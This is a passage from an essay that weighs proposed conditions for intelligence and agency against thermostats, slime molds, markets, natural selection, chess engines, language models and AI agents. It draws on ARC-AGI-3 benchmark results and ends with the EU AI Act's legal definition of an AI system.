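We must also decide who the problem has to be new to. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a task should be new to a system's developers as well as to the system, because otherwise they could have built in the solution. In animals, evolution can build in the solution. A young wasp has never seen a cricket, but her ancestors caught crickets for thousands of generations, so her first catch is weak evidence of intelligence. A cricket that keeps moving away from the burrow is a better test, although nobody knows how often her ancestors faced this problem.

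### Level and rate of learning

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) identifies intelligence with the rate at which a system's skill changes, *S*′(*t*), rather than its level of skill at time *t*, *S*(*t*). Suppose one system scores 90 on the same test on Monday and Friday, while another scores 20 and then 60. Wang would say that the first has more skill but the second is more intelligent. He thinks people tend to confuse skill with intelligence because humans start from similar levels, so whoever knows more at forty has usually learned faster. Machines can start at any level, so a machine's present skill doesn't show how fast it learns.

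A conventional program returns to the same initial state after each run, so its *S*′(*t*) is zero. Many learning systems improve for a while and then level off. Wang reserves "adaptation" for learning that never has to stop, which he expects of a system with too little knowledge and too few resources.

This shortage is the most disputed part of his definition. Legg and Hutter call such clauses either superfluous or wrong. They argue that a limit on resources need not be mentioned if every real system has one, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had ample resources. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Thórisson defends the clause, saying that people often know enough to act by rote, but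 that we would hardly call them intelligent if they did nothing else. Stone (2020) prefers a wider definition in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*.

Rapaport reports another worry, from Daniel Schlegel. If intelligence were adaptation itself, an action would stop being intelligent as soon as the system understood the task well enough that it no longer needed to adapt. A thermostat that took a few weeks to learn a family's schedule would then stop being intelligent once it had learned it. Wang's definition avoids this problem because it refers to the *capacity* to adapt, and the thermostat could still adapt if the family's habits changed.

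Requiring learning excludes the ordinary thermostat, because its *S*′(*t*) is exactly zero. Slime molds pass at a low level if habituation counts as learning, though on Wang's stricter view their learning may level off too soon. Ant colonies show skill when they choose a good nest or get a load through a maze, but only improvement with practice would show that they learn. Wang includes collections of humans or animals among the adaptive systems, which would let in colonies and probably markets.

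Natural selection fails the learning requirement only because Wang limits adaptation to a single system's lifetime. If a whole lineage counts as one system, selection may pass, so the requirement excludes it only if something else determines what counts as the learner.

According to Wang, a good definition should draw a sharp boundary. The only sharp boundary in a rate of learning is at zero, between systems that don't learn and systems that do. Anyone who set a higher threshold would have to explain why, for example, a bee learns fast enough and a slime mold doesn't.

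### Efficiency

Chollet also bases his definition on learning, and describes a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Developers can give a system almost any level of skill through enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so he argues that a fair measure has to allow for both. Very roughly, he divides the difficulty of the generalisation a system achieves by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. If two people with the same prior knowledge play a new card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after a thousand, the first scores higher on this measure. Wang sees an overlap with his own definition, but finds the visual puzzles that Chollet designed as a test too specialised.

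An ordinary thermostat scores zero on Chollet's measure because its makers supplied the whole solution and it generalises nothing. Natural selection starts with almost no built-in knowledge but needs an immense amount of experience, so its score is very low but above zero.

Yudkowsky reached a similar view from his measure of optimisation in bits. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), he observed that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, whereas a person who watches both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He proposed that intelligence is optimisation that works across domains and uses resources efficiently.

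Each half of that definition excludes something that the other half lets in. A thermostat is very efficient, since it achieves its 4.3 bits with very little electricity, but it works in only one domain. Natural selection works in a great many domains but uses enormous resources. Slime molds and ant colonies use few resources and are moderately narrow, so how they rate depends on how finely one divides domains.

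Selection's efficiency depends on what one counts. In a laboratory, bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within about two weeks, while chemists need years to develop a new drug. Selection is therefore more efficient in time but far less efficient in failed attempts, because billions of cells die along the way. Legg and Hutter leave the amount of computation out of their definition, though their formula favours agents that learn from little data. Selection would do badly by that measure because, in Valiant's model, it can't learn from single cases.

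Markets are the hardest of the five to exclude by any of these conditions. They handle goods nobody has traded before, and prices can respond to news within minutes. Their traders also learn from bad bargains. A critic will say that the traders do all the learning and the market only adds up the results. That objection is about how a market works inside, and it would apply however well the market performed.

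## Would requirements on a system's inner workings exclude them?

People usually judge intelligence by behavior, but the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave the best-known reason for also asking how a system works inside. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. A judge types a sentence to a machine that holds this list. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that conversation. When the judge replies, the machine searches again using all three sentences so far, and types the fourth sentence of one of the matches.

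The machine would have a sensible reply to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his games look brilliant but are no evidence that he is.

Nobody could build this machine, because its list would have to contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. That rough estimate assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. Block replied that a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer about possible machines as well as actual ones. One could amend the definition to exclude searches that grow this fast, but he pointed out that this would already be a requirement on the machine's inner workings.

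Legg and Hutter count the machine as intelligent. They don't care whether a system uses a clever method or an absurdly large table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. This is reasonable for finding out what a machine can do, but it fits the ordinary use of "intelligent" less well, since people would stop calling the chess player a genius once they learned his method.

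Block's argument does not exclude a slime mold merely because it lacks neurons. He thought Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. He held only that the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, and he admitted he couldn't say much about what that richness is.

### Memory and changing rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a minimum standard for agency. They sort systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs. A Class I system has no memory, and its output is just the input made larger or smaller, plus some noise. A Class II system has an internal state that reflects earlier inputs, but it follows a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes:

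*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + noise

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

where *I* is the input, *R* is the output, *T* is the rule that connects them, and *G* determines how the latest output alters the rule. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Block's machine would belong to Class II, because it keeps track of the conversation but its list never changes.

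Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineer's name for the same thing, in Class II, though both classes are too low for an agent. Their simulation doesn't settle which class is right, because its switch flips at regular intervals whatever the input, which makes it a timer. A thermostat that turns on at one temperature and off at a higher one seems to belong in Class II. Between those temperatures, whether it heats depends on what happened earlier, and they treat this kind of dependence on the past as a sign of memory.

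Most of the other unwanted cases plausibly reach Class III. The flow through a slime mold's tubes alters the tubes, which alters the later flow. A population of bacteria responds differently to a drug after an earlier dose has killed its weaker members. Traders change their habits after a bad deal, though a market of Gode and Sunder's random programs would stay in Class II at best. The standard is too low to separate these systems from crows, and even a small electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity meets it.

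### Internal models

A stricter requirement is that a system contain a model of its surroundings, as a traveller may have a map in her head. But a well-known theorem seems to imply that anything good at controlling its surroundings already has such a model. If so, the requirement would exclude hardly any system that achieves goals.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, treated regulation as keeping outcomes from varying. They measured the variation by its entropy,

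*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose nights are frosty, cool or mild, and a heater has the settings high, low and off. A regulator that chooses high on frosty nights, low on cool ones and off on mild ones keeps the house at 20 °C every night, so the entropy is zero.

If the house had two equally good heaters, a regulator could choose between them by coin toss and do just as well, but the toss would add needless complexity. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always does the same thing when the system is in the same state, so its actions are a function of the system's states. They called such a regulator a model of the system, and inferred that a brain, so far as it regulates efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models.

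"Model" has a very weak meaning here. If every night were equally cold, the best regulator would always use the same setting, and a switch jammed at that setting would count as a model of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post on the proof, explains that the best regulator behaves as though it first worked out the system's state and then chose an action, but need not do so internally. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) objects that the theorem's notion of an internal model covers systems that don't use one, and concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

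In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the steam-engine governor to argue that good control doesn't require representations. He contrasted the governor with an imaginary device that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The real governor has no such separate steps. Its weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage from them narrows the valve.

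At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical satisfies

cos θ = *g* / (*l*ω²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and ω is how fast they rotate, in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and about 52 degrees at 70. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed. Van Gelder answered that the formula holds only while the speed is steady. When the speed changes, the arms lag behind, and the arms and the engine keep affecting each other. He thought this mutual influence was too close for one to stand for the other. Another philosopher, William Bechtel, replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve mechanism uses it.

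Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a way to accept both the theorem and the apparent counterexamples. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to signals. Roughly, each state of the regulator corresponds to a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states that can occur alongside it while regulation continues. But these beliefs may be trivial. While a thermostat is working well, the room can be anywhere between about 19 and 21 °C whether the heating is on or off, so the thermostat's two states correspond to almost the same belief. Virgo and colleagues also regard the model as something an observer attributes to the system, not a property of the system alone.

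So requiring a model of any kind excludes almost nothing. One could instead require a model that the system uses to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that an agent must at least contain the information for such a model if it achieves a wide variety of many-step goals nearly as well as possible. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment and that the environment's rules stay the same.

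The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. A researcher tells the agent that it will pull the lever ten times, and lets it choose whether to aim for the door opening at most three times or more than three times. She repeats the offer with other numbers in place of three. If the agent's choice switches at around seven, it is treating the lever as if it worked about 70 per cent of the time. More pulls give a finer estimate. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need to contain this information.

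The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one goal. But because the proof uses only the agent's choices, it would also apply to a machine that looks up good moves in an enormous table. The table would contain the information about the lever, but the machine would never reason with it. Anybody who agrees with Block that such a machine isn't intelligent will therefore want to know whether a system reasons with its model, which the theorem doesn't establish.

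Requiring a system to reason with an internal model would exclude thermostats. On present evidence it would also exclude slime molds. The cell can prune a maze without a map, and its slowing before an expected cold spell suggests at most a record of one rhythm. Ant groups may not need a model either, since simulated ants with no information about the puzzle's shape reproduced the real groups' success with the T-shaped load. Traders have ideas about why tin is scarce, but the market itself supplies only a price. Natural selection can't predict what an untried mutation would do.

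A drawback of requiring such a model is that much skilled behaviour doesn't seem to use one either. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it appears to keep rising steadily, without calculating where it will land. She still counts as intelligent because she uses models for other purposes, but some animals may rely on similar tricks for most of what they do.

### Representations with several uses

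In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny proposed a condition between the trivial model and the map. A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, which often comes from a lunging predator. Something inside the cockroach tracks danger, but it drives only one response. Sterelny contrasts this with decoupled representations, which track a feature of the world without being tied to a particular response. Someone who knows where the river is can use this to fetch water, go fishing or avoid a flood, even when the river is out of sight. He argues that such representations are useful because predators and prey hide and mislead, and an animal can't tell beforehand which information it will need.

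A thermostat's reading has one use, and as far as anyone knows, so does a slime mold's trail. A scout bee's dance is less limited, because it indicates a hollow tree far from the swarm and bees also dance about food, but other bees use it mainly to fly to the place. Natural selection stores traces of past environments in genes but has no way to retrieve them for a new purpose.

The price of tin easily meets this condition. A can maker uses it to decide whether to switch materials, a mine owner to decide whether to dig deeper, and a speculator to place a bet, all of them far from whatever made tin scarce. These users are people, so the condition could exclude the market only by requiring that the system itself, and not only its members, use the representation in several ways. It would also have to specify how many uses are enough, which is as hard as deciding how many environments make a wide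 range.

### Learning and the history of a goal

The philosopher Fred Dretske was more concerned with how an internal state comes to control behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because of the correlation. Dretske held that the state then represents red pellets, and that the bird's belief about them governs its pecking.

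If an agent must learn the connection between what it senses and what it does, a thermostat is excluded because an engineer connected its sensor to its switch. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, is excluded because evolution made the connection. Dennett asked why evolution or design shouldn't do as well as learning. One answer is that thermostats and plants would then count as agents, but Butlin concedes that this is unsatisfying. As a partial defence, he suggests that an agent should have some independence from the information its makers built into it.

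He also thinks that Dretske's conditions admit too much. A program that learns to label photographs of pandas meets them, yet it seems to pursue no goal. Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to what an action makes possible later. One method of learning that has this feature keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if the learner does *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

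*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Suppose a rat learns in this way, with γ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at zero. Pressing a lever opens a door to cheese worth 10. For simplicity, assume the rat corrects each error completely. On its first visit, it gets nothing for pressing the lever, so the estimate for pressing stays at zero, while the estimate for eating the cheese rises to 10. On its second visit, pressing the lever leads to a situation the rat now values at 10, so the estimate for pressing rises to 9. The rat has learned to press the lever because of what comes afterwards.

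Butlin compares this with how natural selection gives organs their functions. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts survived by pumping, but a heart isn't an agent. In his view, a whole system has a goal only if a process of learning or selection shaped its behaviour by tracking how one action leads to later rewards.

This makes goals depend on the past. Butlin accepts that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact replica of a living person, the replica would not immediately be an agent, even though it would talk and plan just like the original. Bennett thought that a creature's origin was irrelevant to what it believes and wants. This objection is even stronger for intelligence, because a replica that proved a new theorem in its first hour would surely be intelligent.

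Requiring a system to learn from the results of its own actions would exclude the slime mold on present evidence. A cell that gets used to quinine may only be reacting to repeated exposure, and nobody has shown that it learns to cross the quinine because crossing leads to food. A thermostat that records when people are at home also fails, because it learns their schedule rather than the effects of its own actions. An ant colony would qualify only if the colony as a whole learned from the later results of what it did. Individual traders meet the condition, but the market does not, because it has no reward of its own.

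Butlin would see it as a strength of his account if it excluded most populations. Ordinary selection favours a variant only for the offspring it leaves, not for later benefits it makes possible. The bacteria that Barnett and his colleagues forced to alternate between two forms are a harder case, because a high mutation rate spread among them by making later switches possible. But the researchers had arranged for successful lineages to replace failed ones.

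### An individual with its own norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three requirements for an agent. It must be an individual whose own activity separates it from its surroundings, it must be an active source of its interactions with them, and it must act according to norms that come from its own organisation. A bacterium, for example, builds its membrane and powers its own swimming. Food is good for it because it would fall apart without food, and nobody had to choose that standard for it.

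The argument for these requirements is that an action needs someone or something to perform it and a standard by which it can succeed or fail. They also help with a problem Bedau left open when he said that a plant has interests and a draining vortex doesn't. The vortex keeps going while water flows, but it doesn't adjust how it interacts with its surroundings to preserve itself.

Markets have trouble meeting both the requirement that a system be a distinct individual and the requirement that it have norms of its own. Miners, can makers and bankers all take part in the tin market, but they take part in many other markets too, and nothing the tin market does separates it from those markets. Efficiency is a standard that economists apply to markets, and a market doesn't fall apart when it is inefficient. A stock exchange or a company is a better candidate, since it has members and premises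 and can go bankrupt.

Natural selection fails more completely because it is a process in populations, with no body or boundary to maintain. Even when a species dies out, selection hasn't failed at anything. The thermostat is at least a definite object, but it doesn't build or repair itself, and a freezing room does it no harm.

An ant colony meets the condition because its workers repair the nest, raise replacements for the dead and attack intruders, and what is good for the colony can be fatal for a worker. Plants, bacteria and slime molds also meet it, although slime molds are unusual individuals, since a severed piece soon becomes a complete slime mold and two cells can fuse into one. The condition therefore separates living things from markets and thermostats, but it doesn't distinguish between living things as different as crows and moss.

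It is also unclear why looking after oneself should matter to intelligence. Suppose engineers build, power and repair a device that can prove almost any theorem. It has nothing to lose, so perhaps it isn't an agent in this sense, but its proofs could still show intelligence. People can also follow norms that work against their survival, as when someone fasts to death for a cause. A defender can say that habits and social life give people further norms of their own, but then self-maintenance alone doesn't explain those norms.

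### Acting because of the effect

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The example of a heater wired in reverse can be used again to apply this test to a thermostat. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the heater "on", which stops the heat and makes the room colder. A person who didn't know about the wiring would make the same mistake at first, so a fair test must allow time to discover it. After a week, the person would have changed her behaviour, but the thermostat would still be switching the heater "on" in response to the cold.

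The result changes if the test includes the process of designing the thermostat. If heaters had always cooled rooms, the engineer would have connected the switch the other way round. The thermostat therefore behaves as it does partly because heaters warm rooms, but only through the engineer's design. It passes the test together with the engineer but fails alone. That is a sensible division of the credit, though it makes the verdict depend on where one draws the line around the system.

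By the same reasoning, natural selection is not excluded. A cuckoo chick might keep pushing eggs out of the nest even if it got less food as a result. But if clearing the nest had always reduced the chicks' food, selection would have favoured chicks that left the eggs alone. The lineage's behaviour therefore depends on its effects, even if no single chick's behaviour does.

The test also distinguishes markets of people from markets of Gode and Sunder's random programs. Efficiency could not, because the programs were almost as efficient as people in their normal setting. If paying for tin no longer brought any tin, human buyers would stop paying, but the programs would go on bidding. Like the programs, the army ants in the circular mill kept following the scent when it no longer led them anywhere. A good experiment on slime molds would change what happens when the cell reaches its food and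 test whether it then takes a different route. The habituation experiments don't settle this, because they repeat a stimulus without changing what the cell's own movements lead to.

A simple addition can be enough to pass the test for one change. A manufacturer could add a part that reverses the thermostat's switch whenever the room has cooled for an hour with the heating supposedly on. The thermostat would then cope with a heater wired in reverse, but not with a broken boiler or an open window. In those two cases, the new part would make it switch the heating off when the room was cold. To exclude such a device, the test has to cover many changes that the manufacturer did not foresee, and somebody must again decide how many are enough.

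## Which of these conditions also exclude AI systems?

A condition that excludes thermostats is of little use to somebody who wants a definition of intelligence to cover AI if it excludes AI as well. Three kinds of AI system make good test cases because their weaknesses differ: a chess engine, a language model whose weights stay the same after training, and an agent that combines such a model with tools and a memory. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to a given text.)

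### A chess engine

Deep Blue passes two conditions that most of the unwanted cases fail. Assuming that it is trying to win predicts its moves better than any short description that doesn't mention a goal. It also reasons with a model, because before it moves it works out the positions that various moves and replies would lead to.

A chess engine fails the range condition because it can only play chess. A conventional engine also fails the learning condition, because it plays its thousandth game just as it would have played its first. Newer engines learn by playing millions of games against themselves, but developers usually stop updating the weights before release.

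Novelty is harder to judge. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes AI's superhuman results at games like Go to shortcuts based on memorisation and retrieval. That is a little unfair, because a game of Go or chess soon reaches positions that nobody has played before, and stored answers don't cover those. But the rules and the aim never change, so the novelty is slight.

### A language model with fixed weights

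A language model meets the condition of range, at least for tasks that people can put into words. It can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. It does less well on learning, because its weights don't change when people correct it in conversation. Even if a thousand people correct the same mistake, the next conversation starts from the same state as the last.

Within a conversation, however, the model's behaviour changes. A user can explain the rules of a card game she has just invented, and the model can then play by them. Researchers call this in-context learning. It meets the same definition of learning as habituation in slime molds if the stored conversation counts as part of the model's internal state.

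One objection is that the model only applies the same fixed rule to a longer input. *E. coli* also applies a fixed rule to a trace of what it sensed a moment ago, and that isn't enough for learning. But the bacterium's trace affects only how soon it tumbles, while a conversation can give the model a new game, a new word or a correction. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, though it depends on the range of behavior affected as much as on learning.

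The model forgets what it learned in a conversation once the conversation ends, but this matters less. A person with severe amnesia who learned a card game in an afternoon and forgot it by evening would still have played intelligently.

### Learning new games

The best evidence on how well such models handle something new comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Chollet co-founded the organisation that built it. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and accepts a few simple actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a square. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. To make sure that players couldn't succeed by luck, the designers ran random play for a million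 steps and required that it never beat a level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were new to the game. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games, describes the penalty for extra actions as quadratic. If the human figure for a level is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it earns

(20/40)² = 25 per cent

of the credit. Reasoning between actions costs nothing.

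In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. By 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent for a model from the AI company Anthropic. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went much higher, but its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses:

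| Harness | What carries over between actions | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with features that OpenAI designed | The model's earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

Only the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness.

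OpenAI had already tested how memory affected Sol. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and summarising long histories raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the comparison is informative because both runs used the same model. The result resembles the experiment in which slime molds got stuck behind a barrier when old slime hid their trails. In both cases, losing the record of earlier attempts made the system much worse at a new problem. Sol's improvement during a game therefore depended on what it retained, not on any change to its weights.

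These results are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can acquire a skill efficiently. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

But Chollet's measure divides what a system achieves by its prior knowledge as well as its experience, and the count of actions covers only experience of the game itself, not what Astra learned in training. Practice on similar games would reduce the number of actions, but the score would not account for that practice. This is a serious possibility, because the ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. When the foundation checked Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the colour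 code of those puzzles, which the prompt had not mentioned.

Unlike most of life, the games also have deterministic rules and fixed goals. This is one reason ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can learn every skill a person can.

### Agents and norms of their own

An AI agent also has tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and often a memory that lasts between sessions. Even if its weights are fixed, a correction it records in one session can change what it does in a later one.

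Agents also provide clearer evidence of reasoning with a model. In one test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code during the games. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and the patrols' movements. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the combined performance of Astra and its tools, and that the human players had no such tools.

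All three kinds of AI system fail if intelligence requires norms of one's own. People build, power and repair them, and nothing in a chess engine decays when it loses. Requiring life would also exclude them while admitting bacteria and moss, which is the opposite of what someone would want if they were trying to include AI and exclude the simplest organisms.

Several recent papers try to define an agent in a way that excludes thermostats without requiring life. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the test from *Discovering Agents*. They require a system to choose actions that serve an objective, to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. They distinguish this freedom in choosing means from the stronger ability to set one's own ends, which they do not require. Their grades for three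 systems are:

| | Choosing actions | Representing outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None | None |
| Language model | Uses the state of the conversation | Associations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to context |
| Person | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagines what would have happened otherwise | Reflects on how to learn |

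A thermostat is therefore not an agent, while a language model is one to some degree. A chess engine would probably fail the condition on adapting, because it would keep planning with the old rule if somebody changed how the knight moves. The middle grade for outcomes seems too low for the best models of 2026. For example, Astra recorded in its notes what its actions did in games it had not encountered before, which goes beyond associating prompts with responses.

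In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning several steps, and maintain an awareness of the environment's state between interactions. Basic chatbots fail these requirements, and so would a thermostat, because it has a fixed target and plans nothing. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that feedback explains how a system approaches a target but not which of several targets matters now, so an agent must also weigh what is important in its situation. A thermostat never has to do this. A personal assistant, however, may receive an urgent warning from work, a batch of messages about a school event and a reminder that its user has not moved for hours, and have to judge which deserves an interruption.

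These are definitions of agency, so a system that doesn't meet them could still be intelligent. But the reasons for excluding the thermostat overlap with the conditions on intelligence, especially learning and the use of a model.

### Ten systems and six conditions

The table treats each system as a whole. "Goal" means describing the system as having a goal predicts its behaviour better than any equally short description without one. "Model" means the system uses a model to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried. A question mark means the answer is disputed.

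| | Goal | Wide range | New problems | Learning | Model | Own norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Slime mold | ? | ? | Yes | ? | No | Yes |
| Bee swarm | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | Yes |
| Market | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Natural selection | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | No |
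| Language model, fixed weights | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| Agent with tools and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One rule about flow explains how the slime mold prunes a maze without reference to a goal, but no single rule yet explains its responses to cold, light and quinine. A market often moves back towards efficiency, though its behaviour fits other goals about as well. Biologists understand organs better by asking what selection "wanted", but in a forest of competing trees, the only goal that fits selection is one it cannot fail to reach. People can predict many of a language model's replies by assuming that it wants to help, but a critic will say that it only continues text in the way its training favoured.

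The range of environments a slime mold can handle depends on whether mazes, light and bitter chemicals count as different ones, and the range of tasks a market can do depends on whether trading tin and trading radio frequencies count as different.

Requiring a system to solve new kinds of problems would exclude a chess engine, which meets new positions but always plays the same game. It would also exclude the bees on Appledore Island, because choosing a cavity was a familiar task for them even though the boxes were new. A market can serve new aims, but those aims belong to people.

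Learning is the most disputed condition. The slime mold gets used to quinine, which may involve little more than absorbing it. Scout bees learn, but a swarm stops searching once it has a home, so it has little chance to improve with practice. Traders learn from bad bargains, and a critic will say that only the traders learn, not the market. Selection learns only if a whole lineage counts as one learner. The language model learns only if its conversation counts as part of it, and the agent learns only if its stored notes count as part of it.

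Language models may not reason with a model of the world, since their replies might come from associations alone. Astra's success in unfamiliar games makes that explanation less likely. A market may also lack a model of the world, even though its traders have them.

### A combination that nearly works

Reasoning with a model separates the cases better than any other condition in the table. The chess engine and the agent meet this condition, and there is a good case that the language model does too. The ball, the thermostat, the slime mold, the swarm and natural selection don't meet it.

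A car's navigation system also passes, because it predicts how long each route would take, including routes that nobody in the car has driven. So does a heating controller that simulates the house under tomorrow's forecast to choose when to start the boiler. Also requiring a wide range would exclude both devices but still admit the agent, the person and probably the language model. However, it would exclude the chess engine too, which many people regard as a standard example of AI. Lowering the threshold for range doesn't help, because playing chess is not obviously a broader task than planning routes throughout Europe.

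The combination of conditions excludes the market only if the traders' models don't count as the market's own. An AI agent also gets its reasoning from a part, the language model inside it, but that model's predictions determine what the whole agent does next, whereas no trader's prediction determines the price of tin. A company whose directors plan its next move is more like the agent, and so is a team of AI agents that works to a common plan.

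### The European Union's legal definition

The EU's AI Act has to separate AI from ordinary software because its rules apply only to AI systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system must have objectives, stated or not, and must infer from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

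The Act's wording closely follows the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2023. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment, while the Act includes both points in its one-sentence definition.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the word "may" in the EU AI Act's definition makes adaptation optional. The Act can therefore cover a language model with fixed weights, whether or not such a model learns in use. The definition also allows for implicit objectives, which people may deduce from a system's behaviour.

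Most of the excluded systems fail the requirement to infer. According to the guidelines, this requirement refers largely to how developers build the system, either by machine learning or from encoded knowledge. The definition excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as an ordinary thermostat.

The European Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, and the official text is dated 29 July. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #23* lists four kinds of system that the guidelines exclude: basic mathematical optimisation, simple data processing, classical heuristics (predefined rules of thumb for solving problems) and basic statistical prediction. The Commission accepts that some of these can infer "in a narrow manner", but says they have too little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output on their own. Its examples of optimisation methods include linear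 and logistic regression, which fit a simple formula to data.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, criticizes these grounds. The guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and they exclude some systems that technically use machine learning because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. ICCL argues that how long people have used a method should be irrelevant. This is a good objection, since an old method doesn't infer any less because of its age. Someone refused a bank loan may also care little whether the refusal came from a simple formula or a large neural network.

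Chess engines are hard to classify under this boundary. An engine that learned from its own games uses machine learning, so it seems to qualify. One that searches ahead and scores positions by rules its programmers wrote looks like a classical heuristic system, but the guidelines also list searching as one of the ways knowledge-based AI can reason. Two engines that always chose the same moves could therefore have different legal status because they were built differently.

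The guidelines leave room for such cases. They are not binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

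## Is intelligence a natural kind, or a matter of degree and of the observer?

A court can decide what the EU's AI Act covers, but not whether a slime mold is intelligent. People often say of such cases that intelligence is a matter of degree, that it depends on the observer, and that there is no fact of the matter, as though each claim followed from the others.

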